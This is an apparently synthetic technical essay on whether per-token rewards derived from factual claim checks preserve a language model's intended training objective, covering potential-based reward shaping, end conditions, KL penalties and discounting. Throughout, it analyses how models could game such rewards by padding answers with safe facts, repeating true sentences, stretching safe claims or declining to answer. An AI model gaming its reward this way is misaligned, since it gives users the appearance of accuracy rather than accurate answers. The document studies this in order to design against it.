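# When dense per-token rewards from claim checks preserve or distort the intended objective

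## Claim checks, token rewards and the objective they are meant to serve

Large language models write fluent text that is often wrong in places. A short biography may have the right birthplace and university but an invented prize, which researchers call a hallucination. One way to train a model out of this is to break its answer into claims, which are single factual statements that can be checked separately, compare each claim with evidence, and use the results in training. Some of these methods produce one score for the whole answer. Others give a reward to each token, the word or piece of a word that the model produces at each step, with positive rewards for tokens in true claims and negative rewards for tokens in false ones.

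Per-token rewards from claim checks are meant to serve a goal the designers already had, but they can end up replacing it. A model may come to earn more reward by padding an answer with safe facts, repeating one of them, or hardly answering. This can happen even when every check is correct, because the arithmetic of the rewards is enough to cause it. Understanding when it happens requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, an account of how a judgment about a claim becomes a reward on a token, and a decision about what the goal was.

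### Writing as a sequence of choices

In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more of them. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) describes the usual way to apply this to a language model. The situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the end gives the new situation, with no randomness in this step. The policy is the model itself, which gives each possible next token a probability. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) adds a maximum length, so that every response ends.

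A token reward is a number credited to one token. A response-level reward, also called a sparse reward, is a single number for the whole response, equivalent to token rewards that are zero everywhere except at the last token. The return is the sum of all the rewards a response collects. In other uses of reinforcement learning, a discount factor shrinks later rewards, but Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language-model training usually applies none. Without discounting, moving a reward from one token to another in the same response does not change the return.

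The move does change the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from a given token to the end:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward on token $t$ and $T$ is the last token. Suppose a response makes three claims, the second of them false, and the rewards at the ends of the claims are +1, −1 and +1. The return is 1. The reward-to-go is 1 throughout the first and third claims. It is 0 throughout the false claim, because each token is also credited with the rewards that come after it, and the third claim's +1 cancels the −1.

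Training then raises or lowers the probability of each token the model wrote. The size and direction of the push come from the update weight, which most papers call the advantage:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $x$ the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $A_t$ that token's update weight. A positive weight makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative weight makes it less likely. The simplest choice of weight is the reward-to-go. Lambert shows that subtracting any quantity that depends only on the text so far leaves the average update unchanged and reduces the noise. A verdict on a claim can therefore enter training either as a reward, from which the algorithm computes weights, or directly as a weight. The reward and the weight can differ, as they do for the false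 claim above, which has a reward of −1 and a reward-to-go of 0.

Most set-ups also charge the model for drifting. The KL penalty is a cost proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the policy $\pi$ and a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on factuality training, states the resulting objective in its standard form:

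$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big(R(x,y)\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$R$ is the reward of response $y$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Clay and colleagues, the penalty keeps the language fluent and limits reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers wanted from it. The penalty also changes the best policy from one that always gives a top-scoring response to one that gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$. Doubling every reward then shifts the best policy exactly as halving $\beta$ would, even though the responses keep their ranking by reward. Lambert reports that many people who train reasoning models now switch the penalty off, so one has to check in each case whether it is used.

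Two algorithms turn rewards into update weights in nearly all of this work. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the older one, PPO, which trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward-to-go from each position. A token's update weight is roughly the reward-to-go that actually followed minus the prediction, so tokens in the same response can have different weights. PPO also limits the size of each step. It compares a token's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that wrote the response, and once that ratio has moved by more than a set fraction (often 0.2) in the direction the weight favours, the token stops contributing to the update. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with a limit of 0.2 and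 −0.39 with no limit or penalty.

The other algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek and doesn't use a value function, which is typically a network as large as the policy. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the weight given to every token in that response. If four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the weights are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Lambert also describes a variant for step-by-step rewards, in which a token's weight is the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that follow. Nearly all the factuality methods below start from the plain version, with one weight per response.

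### From a claim to its tokens

To turn a response into token-level rewards, a training system has to extract the claims, check them, and trace each result back to the text. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this pipeline, which splits a response into sentences and has the language model list the factual statements in each. Working sentence by sentence gives finer claims and makes them easier to trace back to the text. A claim must also make sense outside its paragraph. Nobody can check "he won it in 1921" without knowing who won what, so *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has OpenAI's GPT-4o replace pronouns and fill in omissions as it extracts claims.

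The checker, usually another language model, then compares each claim with evidence from documents supplied with the question, retrieved Wikipedia articles, or web search results, and gives a verdict. Wen and colleagues use five labels (correct, hedged correct, vague, hedged wrong, wrong). Xie and colleagues take a support score $h$ between 0 and 1 and convert it to $2h-1$, so that full support becomes +1, contradiction becomes −1 and an undecided score of 0.5 becomes 0. Both kinds of verdict depend on the evidence, so a true claim that the documents never mention can be marked unsupported, and a false claim can pass if the document contains the same mistake. VeriScore, a published checking program, needed about two minutes per response until Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran its model calls and searches in parallel. This cut the time to under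 five seconds, fast enough to use while a model trains.

Tracing a verdict back to its tokens takes care because the extracted claim is often a rewording of the original. Wen and colleagues use text matching to find the statement in the response and put the whole truthfulness reward on the statement's last token. Xie and colleagues mark every token the claim came from. They match from left to right so that a second mention of a name is not tied to the first, and they discard claims they cannot locate. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) penalises only the wrong tokens in a false claim. For example, if only the figure is wrong in the claim that total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024, the method penalises only the tokens of "11.4%".

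All of these steps introduce errors. Li and colleagues had people annotate 90 samples and compared the annotations with their pipeline's output. The pipeline found 88.8% of the claims that the annotators found. It flagged 92.4% of the hallucinated claims, but only 81.3% of the claims it flagged were actually hallucinated. When it flagged a claim correctly, it located the hallucinated tokens with 94.6% precision.

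The reason to use per-token rewards is that a single score per response treats true and false claims alike. Take a response with twelve true claims and four false ones, all of the same length. If its score falls below the group's average, GRPO gives every token the same negative weight, and three quarters of the claim tokens it makes less likely belong to true claims. Where false tokens are only a few percent of the response, as Li and colleagues found in financial question answering, nearly all of the penalty falls on true text. A single score can also reinforce false text. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a database query in which only the selected column is wrong. Credit from other rewards outweighs the penalty, so training reinforces the whole query, including the wrong column. Scoring each sentence separately only partly solves the problem. In a pilot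 study on 100 questions, Xie and colleagues found that single reasoning steps often mix true and false facts, and that a shared score gave a substantial portion of the facts credit of the wrong sign.

This complaint is about noise rather than bias. In Lambert's derivation, the total reward multiplied by the sum of the token gradients equals, on average over many sampled responses, the gradient of the expected reward. A true claim that is penalised for the false claims around it in one response is rewarded when it appears with better claims in another. Leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation and the limits on step size, training on a response-level reward therefore optimises that reward without bias, but slowly. Li and colleagues also warn that misplaced penalties push models toward short, cautious answers. Finer credit assignment would not remove all of this pressure. When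 a single false claim gives the whole response a low score, a short answer is safer because it has fewer chances to be wrong, no matter which tokens are penalised.

*ASTERISM* (2026) lists several alternatives to claim checks for dividing up a response's reward, including PPO's value function, restarting the model from the middle of a response to see how it turns out, and process reward models, which are learned models that score the intermediate steps of a solution. Unlike these alternatives, claim checks add information from outside the response-level reward. This information can speed up learning, but it can also change what the model learns to do.

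### Two meanings of "the intended objective"

In some of this work, the goal is a correct answer or text that people prefer, and the claim checks are there to help the model learn to produce it. Li and Ng, for example, want the model to answer correctly. They took 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, did not, and traced most of the failures to wrong reasoning steps. A reward for the final answer ignores those steps and gives no signal when every sampled answer is wrong. So they start with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and add the average score of the reasoning sentences. Each sentence scores +1 if the evidence entails it, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it.

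Claim rewards preserve the objective if any policy that is best with them included is also best by the answer reward alone. A theorem on reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to speed up learning, describes additions that always meet this condition. Simply adding a claim score to the answer reward may not meet it. Li and Ng add the two, so a wrong answer whose reasoning the evidence fully supports earns 0 + 1 = 1, while a correct answer whose reasoning averages −0.2 earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Xie and colleagues also add an answer reward and an average factual score, but their answer reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and their factual score is always strictly between −1 and +1. If both responses follow the required format, the sum of these two terms is positive for a correct answer and negative for an incorrect one, so a wrong answer cannot outscore a correct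 one.

Li and Ng could fairly reply that they want sound reasoning as well as correct answers. If so, the sum is their objective, and the comparison doesn't count against it.

That reply switches to the other meaning, in which the claim score is itself the goal and only has to be spread over tokens. Wen and colleagues are in this position. Their objective is the expected sum of their token rewards, which cover truthfulness and informativeness, with no separate reward for a correct answer. The objective is preserved if the token rewards add up to the whole-response score for every response the model could write. The return then equals the score, so both have the same best policy, with or without a KL penalty. If the token rewards add up to something else, for example because a claim earns more when it takes more words, training will optimize that sum instead of the score.

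The same token rewards can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Giving +1 for each true claim and −1 for each false one reproduces a claim score exactly, but adding these token rewards to a reward for correct answers may well change which policy is best.

Treating the claim score as the goal also leaves open which claim score to use. Chen and colleagues add the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims, a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of supported claims, and a bonus when a language-model judge finds the answer better than a reference answer. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, subtract 0.6 per claim, so a true claim scores 0.4 and a false one scores −0.6, and they give −1 to any response that breaks their rules on format, relevance and checkability. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency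 Reinforcement Learning*, define their ideal objective as a weighted sum of how many of the relevant true facts the answer covers, what share of its claims is true, and how good it is overall. Because nobody can list every relevant fact, they train on a substitute, which they acknowledge differs from the measure they use for final evaluation.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared several training methods by scoring each method's output with the rewards used by the others. After adjusting for length, the rewards disagreed with each other and with the factuality benchmarks. Even a scheme that spread one of these rewards over tokens without error would preserve any flaws in the reward itself.

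### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose someone asks a model about a scientist's career and the model produces three responses, A, B and C. Assume that the checker makes no mistakes and that every token in A and B belongs to exactly one claim.

| Response | Claims | True | False | Tokens per claim | Total claim tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 16 | 12 | 4 | 20 | 320 |
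| C (declines to answer) | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

Scoring by true claims minus false claims ranks B above A, since B scores 12 − 4 = 8 and A scores 5 − 0 = 5. Scoring by the share of claims that are true ranks A above B, since A scores 5/5 = 1.0 and B scores 12/16 = 0.75. The choice of score therefore changes the ranking before any token receives a reward.

Each ranking suits some users. A researcher collecting leads might accept four false claims in return for seven more true ones, but a nurse looking up a dose should not. Token rewards that add up exactly to either score keep that score's ranking, B over A for the first and A over B for the second, so the designer has to choose the score before dividing it among tokens.

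## When added token rewards leave the best policy unchanged

When claim checks are only meant to help a model reach a correct answer, the rewards they add should not change which policy is best. People who trained robots and game-playing agents had trouble with added rewards long before language models. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, describes how learners given extra rewards for progress tended to return repeatedly to an area that gave a positive reward if leaving it carried no penalty. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that lacked a certain form, and proved that rewards with this form leave the best policies unchanged. Porteus had published a version of the result in 1975, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*.

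Token rewards on text always have this form, so checking for it can't show whether they leave the best policy unchanged. For a language model, that depends on a further condition on how responses end.

### The theorem and its proof

A potential assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every situation $s$. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, or prefix. Let $s_0$ be the prompt alone and $s_t$ the prompt plus the first $t$ tokens. Potential-based shaping adds this reward to token $t$:

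$$f_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which equals 1 when there is no discounting. In that case, each token's added reward is the change in potential it causes, which is negative if the potential falls. Ng and colleagues proved that adding these rewards does not change the set of best policies, for any task reward and any choice of potential.

The proof is a matter of adding up the extra rewards. Without discounting, they come to

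$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t = \big(\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots+\big(\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big) = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

When the added rewards are summed, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last potentials remain. The first depends on the prompt, which the policy does not affect. If the last is also the same for all responses, every response to a prompt gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy does not change. With discounting, the reward on token $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^{t-1}$, and the same cancellation leaves $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$.

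*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the parallel between potential-based shaping and potential energy in physics. The energy needed to carry a weight up a hill depends on the heights of the two ends, not on the path. The parallel also explains how shaping stops a learner from repeatedly going back to the same area for reward. Leaving a high-potential area subtracts the shaping reward that entering it added, so without discounting a round trip adds no net shaping reward.

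### The value at the end of a response

Ng and colleagues covered tasks that never end and tasks that finish in a single absorbing state. In an endless task with discounting, $\gamma^T$ shrinks the final term to zero as long as the potential is bounded. In a task with a single absorbing state, every trajectory ends at the same potential. Neither condition holds when a task can stop in different states, so the final term can differ depending on where the task stops.

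Grześ shows the danger with a small example. From one state, one action leads to a finish with reward 100 and another to a finish with reward 0. The potential is 0 at the start, 10 at the good finish and 1,000 at the bad one. With shaping, the good finish yields $100 + 10\gamma$ and the bad one yields $1000\gamma$, so the learner prefers the bad finish whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. In his doctoral thesis, Grześ had proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the two finishes can also have unequal potentials. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops fixes the problem. Without discounting, any other number also works if it is the same at every stopping point.

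A stop forced by a time limit also counts as the end of an episode, even if the same state would be intermediate in another episode. A language model's response that is cut off at the maximum length therefore needs the same final potential as one the model ended itself.

This end condition matters more for text than for a task with two end states, because every complete response is a separate end state. Suppose the potential is the number of true claims so far minus the number of false ones. Response B from the earlier example, with twelve true claims and four false ones, reaches a potential of 8. To meet the end condition with a final potential of 0, its last token must receive a reward of −8. Otherwise, the response keeps its 8 points, and the claim count becomes part of the objective.

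### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse for a designer who knows nothing about the environment. For any added reward that is not a potential difference, there is some environment and task reward for which adding it makes a worse policy score highest. In their abstract, they write that other changes "may yield suboptimal policies" unless one assumes more about the environment. The converse does not imply that such a reward does harm in every environment, or in the one at hand.

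The original proof allows for environments in which any state can follow any other. Jenner and colleagues proved the converse under a weaker assumption, roughly that different actions could lead to different next states. Their version still applies when, for example, the designer knows that a robot moves on a grid but not where the walls are. Someone training a language model knows far more, because the next state is always the old text with one more token on the end.

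When the environment is fixed and known, many other additions are harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that an addition is harmless exactly when every state can be assigned a new value that the originally best actions achieve and all other actions fall short of. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that in any non-trivial environment some harmless additions are not potential-based shaping with a valid end condition. The simplest example is doubling the reward for correct answers. The added reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for others, so it favours only what the original reward already favoured.

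So failing the test of Ng and colleagues does not condemn a claim reward. On text, passing it means even less.

### Why every token reward on text is a potential difference

In chess, several routes can lead to the same position, and a potential must give that position a single value. If the added rewards along two routes to it have different totals, no potential fits them. The potential-based form excludes only rewards with such a mismatch.

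Text has no such crossings. Each token makes the text longer, so no prefix occurs twice in a response, and only one sequence of tokens leads from the prompt to any given prefix. Take any rule that rewards a token by looking at the text up to and including it. With no discounting, define the potential of a prefix as the added reward collected so far:

$$\Phi(s_0)=0,\qquad \Phi(s_t)=f_1+f_2+\dots+f_t$$

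Then $\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1})=f_t$ for every token, so a bonus for each true claim and a bonus for each comma are both potential differences. Jenner and colleagues make the same point with a learner that starts at zero on the number line and can only move away from it, left or right. Since no two routes ever meet, any reward is a potential difference, although most rewards would change which direction is better.

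A model can behave much like the learner that goes round in circles. It cannot return to an earlier prefix, but it can repeat a true sentence. The repetition produces a new prefix with a higher potential, and the potential form includes no penalty for it.

Everything therefore rests on the end condition. With the potential defined as above, its final value is the total added reward, which must be the same for every response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

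$$F(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t = c(x)$$

The constant $c(x)$ may differ from prompt to prompt, because the model does not choose its prompts.

A version of the converse holds for this condition, with the task reward as the unknown instead of the environment. If the additions must leave the best policy unchanged for every possible task reward, their totals must be equal for all responses to the same prompt. Suppose the totals for two responses differ by 2. A task reward could put the response with the smaller total ahead by 1 and leave all other responses far behind. After the addition, the response with the larger total would win by 1.

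For a particular task reward, added totals that differ between responses can still be safe. If the best responses score higher than all others by some margin, and the added totals vary by less than that margin, the top response after the additions is always one of the original best. The rewards of Xie and colleagues stay within this margin, but those of Li and Ng do not. Additions within the margin still break ties between correct answers, in favor of the one with better-supported reasoning.

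This margin protects only the best policy, which training rarely reaches. Skalse and colleagues point out that it can be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies when an algorithm may stop short of the optimum. Suppose right answers earn +1, wrong answers earn −1, and a factual score between −1 and +1 is added. A policy that is right 60% of the time with an average factual score of −0.5 earns 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average. One that is right 50% of the time with an average factual score of 0.5 earns 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The less accurate policy now ranks higher, even though a perfect policy would still beat both. This can't happen if the added token rewards have the same total for every response to a given prompt, because they then shift every policy's expected reward by the same amount.

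The potential above exists only if a token's reward does not depend on later tokens. Wen and colleagues meet this requirement by putting the truthfulness reward on the statement's last token. Spreading the same verdict over all the tokens of the claim violates this requirement, since the reward on "born" then depends on the year that follows. The response's total reward still determines which policy is best. But an algorithm that weights each token by its reward-to-go ignores the rewards on earlier tokens, including the part that the current token determines, so its average update no longer follows the total reward. Forbes and colleagues describe a related restriction on earlier conversion methods, which work only if the extra reward does not depend on future actions.

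### Moving a reward instead of adding one

The same condition applies if the intended objective is instead the claim score itself. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) takes a task whose reward arrives only at the end and redistributes that reward over the steps that led to it. It calls two versions of a task return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if every episode has the same return in both. Return-equivalent tasks have the same best policies, so a redistribution that keeps every policy's expected return the same leaves the best policy unchanged, even if it credits the wrong steps.

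Redistribution is a special case of shaping because the token-by-token differences between the redistributed and original rewards sum to zero for every response, which is the end condition with $c(x)=0$. Skalse and colleagues prove the converse in a discounted setting where finished episodes stay in their final state with zero reward. If two reward functions give every possible episode the same return, they can differ only by potential-based shaping whose potential is zero at the start and end, apart from rewards on steps that can never happen.

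The weaker definition is useful when the checker is a language model whose verdicts vary from run to run. For each response, only the average total over the checker's runs has to equal the intended score, or differ from it by a constant that is the same for all responses to the prompt.

### What a KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty, no margin is wide enough to make unequal totals safe. The exact rewards now matter as well as their order. Recall that the best policy is

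$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the penalised objective shows why it is best:

$$\mathbb{E}\big(R(x,y)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. Now add a total $F$ to the reward. The odds of response $y_1$ against response $y_2$ change by the factor

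$$e^{(F(x,y_1)-F(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

If all responses have the same added total, the factor is always 1 and the best policy does not change. If two responses that the reference model could write have different totals, the odds between them change, whatever the task reward is. The end condition is therefore both sufficient and necessary here, for each task reward taken separately.

Because of the exponential, modest differences in added reward can change the odds between responses a lot. At $\beta=1$, an added difference of 3 multiplies the odds by $e^3$, or about 20. Suppose a correct answer earns 5 and a wrong one earns 0, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the claim rewards add 3 to the wrong one. The correct answer still ranks first, by 5 to 3, but its odds relative to the wrong answer fall from about 148:1 to about 7:1. If these are the only two responses, the wrong answer's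 probability rises from under 1% to about 12%. At $\beta=0.1$, an added difference of 0.3 has the same effect on the odds.

Skalse and colleagues proved a theorem for a similar case, in which training rewards the policy for keeping its choices random instead of penalizing it for moving away from a reference model. Two rewards then produce the same policy exactly when they differ only by potential-based shaping and changes in how a reward is divided among an action's random outcomes. Adding a token to a text has no random outcomes, so only potential-based shaping leaves the policy unchanged.

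### Discounting and response length

With discounting, giving every response the same final potential is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if that potential is zero, because the final term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, depends on the response length $T$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a final potential of 1, this term is 0.61 for a 50-token response and 0.04 for a 320-token response. A positive final potential would therefore favour short responses, and a negative one would favour long ones.

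Rewards that cancel without discounting may no longer cancel when discounted. Suppose token 10 receives +1 for a true claim and the closing token, number 300, receives −1 to offset it. Discounted at 0.99 per token, the bonus is worth 0.91 and the penalty only 0.05, so most of the bonus remains. Offsetting it at the closing token alone would take a reward of about −18. The shaping formula instead spreads the penalty across tokens. While the potential stays at 1, each token receives $\gamma\cdot 1-1=-0.01$, and a final penalty of 1 at the end cancels the rest of the bonus.

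In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a token reward for language models that would leave the best policy unchanged. They train a network to estimate at each token how much of the response remains, on a scale that approaches −1 when the end is far off and 0 when it is near. They suggest using this estimate as a potential $\Phi$, set to 0 at the end of the response, with the same discount factor in the shaping and in the task's return. A token that brings the response closer to its end would earn a positive reward, but the discounted total would be $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every response, so the shaping would not favor shorter responses overall. They contrast this with a penalty on each token, which does favor shorter responses. They have not used the estimate as a shaping reward in training.

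Discounting also affects the task reward. A reward of 1 for a correct answer is worth 0.61 after 50 tokens and 0.04 after 320, so short correct answers score higher than long ones even without a claim reward. As Lambert notes, language-model training usually avoids these problems by not discounting.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the checker while the model trains, or to build the potential from a network that keeps learning. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to such cases in 2012 by letting the potential depend on time as well:

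$$f_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_t,t)-\Phi(s_{t-1},t-1)$$

The potential value used on entering a state is reused on leaving it, even if the potential function has changed since, so the terms cancel as before. Jenner and colleagues derive the same formula from their analogy with physics.

Later papers disagree about how far the guarantee extends to potentials that change during training. Müller and Kudenko (2026) rely on it fully in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They train simulated robots on tasks such as opening a drawer, using a potential learned from a vision-language model's judgments of which of two images is closer to the goal, and retrain the potential as the robot learns. Zhang and colleagues hold that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes together with the policy, and they recommend freezing the potential.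 Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the standard guarantee only for fixed potentials and treats the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the learner's stability as unresolved.

For text, much of this dispute goes away if one considers the objective separately from the learner. A model usually finishes a response before anyone scores it, so a single version of the potential can score the whole response. With a final value of 0 and no discounting, the added rewards then sum to the negative of that version's value for the prompt. This total is the same for every response to that prompt scored with that version, so each version gives an objective with the original ranking. If a batch mixes responses scored with different versions, their totals differ for reasons unrelated to the text. Müller and Kudenko recompute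 the shaping rewards of stored experience after each retraining, and fixing the potential of the bare prompt at 0 would also keep the totals equal. A value network fitted to the old potential makes wrong predictions until it catches up, which may never happen if the potential changes quickly. That can make training unstable, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

Potentials that depend on the next action are riskier. According to Forbes and colleagues, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for turning any reward into a potential of this kind that changes over time, and Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy. The risk arises because the starting value in the telescoping sum is now $\Phi(s_0,y_1)$, which depends on the first token of the response. The total added reward can therefore differ between responses unless the learner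 corrects for it.

### Valid shaping as a baseline

Shaping that meets the end condition cannot teach a model to prefer true claims. The reason becomes clear from the reward-to-go. Without discounting, shaping changes it to

$$G'_t = G_t + \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

where $\Phi(s_T)$ is the same for all responses. The term $\Phi(s_{t-1})$ depends only on the text before token $t$. Subtracting any such quantity, which researchers call a baseline, leaves the average update unchanged, as Lambert shows. All that valid shaping can do, when training uses full returns, is to subtract a baseline.

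For example, a response might contain three claims and receive a final task reward of $R$. The potential is the number of true claims so far minus the number of false ones, and it returns to 0 at the closing token. The first and third claims are true, and the second may be true or false.

| Tokens | Reward-to-go if the second claim is false | Reward-to-go if the second claim is true |
|---|---|---|
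| First claim | $R$ | $R$ |
| Second claim | $R-1$ | $R-1$ |
| Third claim | $R$ | $R-2$ |
| Closing token | $R-1$ | $R-3$ |

The tokens of the second claim get the same weight whether the claim is true or false, except as far as its truth affects $R$. A false claim subtracts 1 from the reward immediately but reduces the later deduction by the same amount. The weights on the third claim and the closing token do differ, but by then the second claim is fixed, and the difference averages out over everything the model might write next.

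With plain GRPO, shaping doesn't change the weight any token gets. It raises every response's score by the same constant, which is removed when the group's average is subtracted, and it leaves the standard deviation unchanged. With PPO, the value network gradually learns to predict the shaped reward-to-go, which is the original reward-to-go minus the potential plus a constant. Once it has learned this, subtracting its prediction cancels the shaping, so shaping only gives training a head start. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a family of algorithms that learn the value of each action, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial value estimates come from the potential.

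A well-chosen potential can make training less noisy. Suppose that from a certain prefix the model reaches a correct answer 90% of the time, for a reward of 1. Without a baseline, the next token gets a weight of 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Subtracting a potential of 0.9 changes these weights to 0.1 and −0.9, which reduces the average squared weight, a rough measure of noise, from 0.9 to 0.09. The ideal potential is therefore close to the expected final reward, and claim verdicts help to the extent that they predict it. A raw claim count is a poor potential because it can be far from the expected reward. In response B, the count reaches 8 just before the end, so with an answer reward of 0 or 1, the last token gets a weight of −7 when the answer is right and −8 when it is wrong.

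Arjona-Medina and colleagues aim for this ideal directly by training a network to predict the final return from a sequence of states and actions. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, their method learned exponentially faster than several alternatives, including reward shaping. It also improved PPO's scores on Atari games, most clearly in games with delayed rewards.

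Preserving the best policy does not by itself speed up learning. Forbes and colleagues tested several methods that preserve it on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are extremely rare. Only their own method beat an agent that received an exploration bonus without this safeguard. Their method changes the bonus only where it would alter which actions are best, so the bonus can still rank inferior actions. On text, such a reward could favour well-supported reasoning among wrong answers, as long as all the best answers stayed tied. But the total added reward would differ between answers, so under a KL penalty it would change the best policy.

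To make the model prefer true claims among equally good answers, a designer has to give those answers different total rewards, which makes the preference part of the objective. Fading the bonus out before training ends returns the objective to the task reward. The shaping theorem does not apply to reweighting the update by claim verdicts.

### Mistaken verdicts

The theorem holds for any potential, including one built from wrong verdicts. If a checker marks every invented prize as true, the tokens that name the prize earn a reward they don't deserve, and the closing token's reward cancels it. As long as the end condition holds, the best policy stays the same. The error only affects how fast the model learns, although it can slow learning a lot. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential can slow convergence and waste exploration.

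Müller and Kudenko rely on this tolerance. They use a vision-language model's judgments of images only to compute a potential, so the model can be small and cheap to run. They expect its mistakes to reduce the speed-up without making the final policy worse. They still keep the potential below 0.9, against a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The last step therefore gives a net reward of at least 0.1 after the potential drops to zero, so the robot has an immediate reason to finish.

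The guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged depends on using the same verdicts for the token rewards and for the final term that cancels them. If the system scores claims as the response unfolds and then rechecks the whole response to compute the final term, any disagreement between the two passes stays in the total reward. Random disagreements that average to zero for each response don't change the best policy. But if the second pass tends to find more true claims in long responses than the first did, the final term subtracts more than the token rewards added, and the model learns to write less.

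## Turning claim verdicts into token rewards that add up correctly

A checker returns a list of claims with a verdict on each, but a training algorithm needs a reward for every token. The designer must decide which tokens carry each verdict, what to do when claims share words or can't be found in the text, and how to combine the rewards. Some of these decisions change a response's total reward, and therefore which policy is best. Others leave the total correct but put rewards at the wrong point in the response, so an algorithm that uses the reward-to-go learns something other than the intended objective.

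### The last token or every token

The simplest scheme puts +1 on the last token of each true claim and −1 on the last token of each false one. Response A from the earlier example, with five true claims of ten tokens each, scores 5. Response B, with twelve true and four false claims of twenty tokens each, scores 12 − 4 = 8. If every token of a claim gets the +1 or −1 instead, A scores 5 × 10 = 50 and B scores (12 − 4) × 20 = 160.

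| Response | ±1 on each claim's last token | ±1 on every token of each claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| B | 12 − 4 = 8 | 12 × 20 − 4 × 20 = 160 |

B's total rises from 1.6 to 3.2 times A's only because its claims are twice as long. If the model rewrote A's five facts at 40 tokens each, A's total would rise to 200, exceeding B's without any new facts. Longer false claims also count for more, so a model can gain by stating safe facts at length and risky ones briefly.

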